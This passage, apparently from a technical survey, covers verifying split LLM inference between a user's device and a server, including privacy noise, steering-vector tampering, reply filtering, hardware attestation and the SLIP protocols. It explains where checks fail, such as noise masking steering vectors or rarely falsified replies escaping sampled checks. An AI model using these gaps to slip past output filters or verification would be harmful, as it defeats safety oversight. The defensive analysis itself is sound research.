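Some devices alter their own states to protect the user's privacy. FL-LLaMA adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution) to the hidden states before sending them. In Li and colleagues' HiddenEcho, the client adds noise to the embeddings. Fan and Wang's PriPert chooses noise that makes the prompt as hard as possible to recover while changing the server's output as little as possible. These devices are honest, but their states almost surely match no prompt, so a check that allows only for rounding error would reject them.

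If the server widens the tolerance to allow for the noise, a dishonest device can make a deliberate change of the same size instead of adding noise. The server could ask the device to reveal the noise so that the server can subtract it, but the user would then have no protection.

The server can still detect some kinds of tampering. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 entries, giving it a length of about 64, and the device also adds a steering vector of length 10. The combined length is about 64.8. Since the length of the noise alone varies by about 0.7, the server couldn't detect the vector in a single state. If it knew the text, though, it could compute the correct states itself and average their differences from the received ones over 1,000 tokens. The average noise would have a length of only about 2, while the steering vector, which is the same at every token,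 would keep its length of 10. The server couldn't use averaging to detect a change to one state or changes that varied from token to token.

Moderate noise weakens the check and may give the user little privacy in return. ActInv still recovered text accurately when Fan and Wang added Gaussian noise or set some entries to zero. Dong and colleagues tried rounding, randomly dropping values, noisy embeddings and noise with a formal privacy guarantee. None of these completely prevented recovery, and none stopped their trained-translator attack without greatly reducing the model's usefulness.

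Strong noise harms performance because the model's layers amplify it. At the strongest noise setting Li and colleagues tested, Qwen2-1.5B scored 0.551 on a test of recognising paraphrases, where guessing would score 0.5. HiddenEcho's correction raised the score to 0.660.

Compression interferes with checking less than noise does. If an honest device rounds its states to 8 bits, the server can round its own recomputed states in the same way and compare the two. Only entries close to a rounding boundary should differ, usually by one step.

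### Filtering the reply

In the two-part split, the server can check the reply no matter what the device did to the hidden states. This takes no more compute than in an ordinary service, needs no copy of the device's layers, and works even when the states are noisy. For example, it should catch instructions for making a weapon whether the user got them through a prompt or a steering vector.

A filter that checks only the reply misses harm that depends on the question. For example, "Yes, you can take both together" is good advice for some pairs of medicines and dangerous advice for others. The filter also can't hold back a whole reply. A server that had recovered the prompt could run the device's layers itself, finish the reply, check it against the question and only then release it, as an ordinary chat provider can.

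In the U-shaped split, only the device can make this check.

### Trusted hardware on the device

The server could also check the program that produces the states, instead of the states themselves. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the machine can't read or change. Through attestation, the hardware proves to someone else which program is running there:

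1. The server sends a random number, so that the device can't reuse an old answer.
2. The processor measures the program and model layers in the isolated area, and signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The server checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the official program.
4. The program sets up an encrypted channel to the server from inside the isolated area, so that nothing outside can alter the states on the way.

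This stops a user or a malicious app component from changing states after the layers have computed them. If the program also inserts the system prompt, the user can't remove it. The user can still type a harmful request, though, and malicious software can still change the text before it enters the isolated area.

Attestation doesn't require the server to recover the prompt, though the server may still be able to do so from the states. It also works when the program adds privacy noise, because the server relies on the program to add the noise correctly.

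The main obstacles are memory and physical access. Cunningham's device needed 2.0 GB for its share of Mistral 7B, while Dong and colleagues expect small isolated areas, such as the first version of Intel's SGX, to hold only one or two layers. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) rejects an earlier design built on trusted hardware because it was open to hardware attacks and too expensive for consumer devices. A dishonest user who owns the device has unlimited time to attack it. If they extracted the signing key, they could attest to a program that wasn't running until the manufacturer revoked the key.

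### What the SLIP protocols cover

SLIP, developed mainly at Microsoft, divides the arithmetic within layers instead of splitting the model between two layers. The device does most of the computation. For each important weight matrix W, the server keeps W_C, the few components that matter most, and the device holds the rest, W_D. The model is nearly useless without the components on the server. Refael and colleagues found that removing fewer than ten components from certain matrices in a single layer could ruin a model's ability to predict text.

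In each protected step, the server adds a random mask r to the vector a and sends the sum to the device, which multiplies it by W_D and returns the result. The server subtracts W_D·r, which it computed in advance, and adds its own part, W_C·a. The mask hides a from the device, which could otherwise use it to work out the secret weights.

The 2024 paper covers only theft of the weights. Its proof assumes that the device follows the protocol, and the server doesn't test the products it gets back, so a dishonest device could return false ones. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) also covers a dishonest device. Before the conversation, the server secretly picks a random vector z for each layer and computes z·W_D. After sending x and receiving y from the device, the server checks whether z·y equals (z·W_D)·x.

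Suppose W_D has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x is (1, 1), so the correct y = W_D·x is (3, 7). If z is (5, 2), then z·W_D is (11, 18), and (11, 18)·(1, 1) = 29. The correct y also gives 5×3 + 2×7 = 29, but a false y of (3, 8) gives 31, so the server aborts. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the check takes about 8,000 multiplications, while computing the product itself takes nearly 17 million.

The arithmetic is on whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so it is exact and the check needs no tolerance. With k secret vectors per layer, a false product passes with probability 1/p^k, and over L layers the total risk is at most L/p^k. With 32 layers, one vector per layer and a prime near 2³¹, that is about 1.5 in 100 million. Jain and colleagues define this risk as the chance that the output is wrong given that the server did not abort, but their proof bounds the chance that the output is wrong and the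 server does not abort. The bound in the proof is the relevant number, because if a device always cheated, every output that escaped detection would be wrong and the chance they define would be 1.

SLIP-SEC's check protects against tampering more rigorously than the others, but it doesn't work in an ordinary two-part split. It assumes that both sides know the prompt, so the server knows what the first product should be and computes every nonlinear step itself. In a two-part split, the device runs whole layers on a prompt that the server isn't supposed to see, so the server has no known input to check against. Jain and colleagues prove their result for simple feed-forward networks and say that it applies to any layer with a linear step followed by a nonlinear one.

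The server also saves less work than it seems to, because it has to compute W_D·r in advance for each new mask, which is as much work as the multiplication it hands to the device. It can do this when demand is low, but Refael and colleagues acknowledge that it takes a lot of computation.

### Recomputing a sample of the server's work

A device in a U-shaped split has no memory for the server's layers, but if the model is open-weight it can load one of them at a time. It could check a finished reply like this:

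1. The server sends a short fingerprint of the hidden states that came out of each of its layers.
2. The device picks one layer at random and asks for the states that went in and came out.
3. It checks them against the fingerprints. For the server's first and last layers, it also checks them against the states it sent and received.
4. It loads the layer, recomputes the output and compares the results, with a tolerance for rounding.

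The server has to send the fingerprints before it learns which layer the device picked. Otherwise, it could invent a consistent pair of states for that layer. In Cunningham's split of Mistral 7B, the server runs 28 layers. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token reply, the device would download about 21 MB and repeat 1/28 of the server's work.

A server that ran a compressed version of every layer would probably fail the first check, provided the compression changed the states by more than the tolerance. A server that falsified the output of only one layer in one reply would go undetected 27 times out of 28, and after 83 such replies its chance of having passed every check would be about 5%. The method therefore works better against a server that saves computation on every request than against one that falsifies a single important reply, such as whether a message is a scam. The check also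 happens after the user has read the reply.

If the server's layers are secret, the device can't check the hidden states it receives by recomputing them. Pal, Zahran and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, note that existing tools for verifying a provider's computation typically rely on cryptography such as zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof lets the server show, without revealing its weights, that it ran the agreed computation. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. As their title suggests, Pal and colleagues look for a method that needs less computation in the mechanisms that protect users' privacy.
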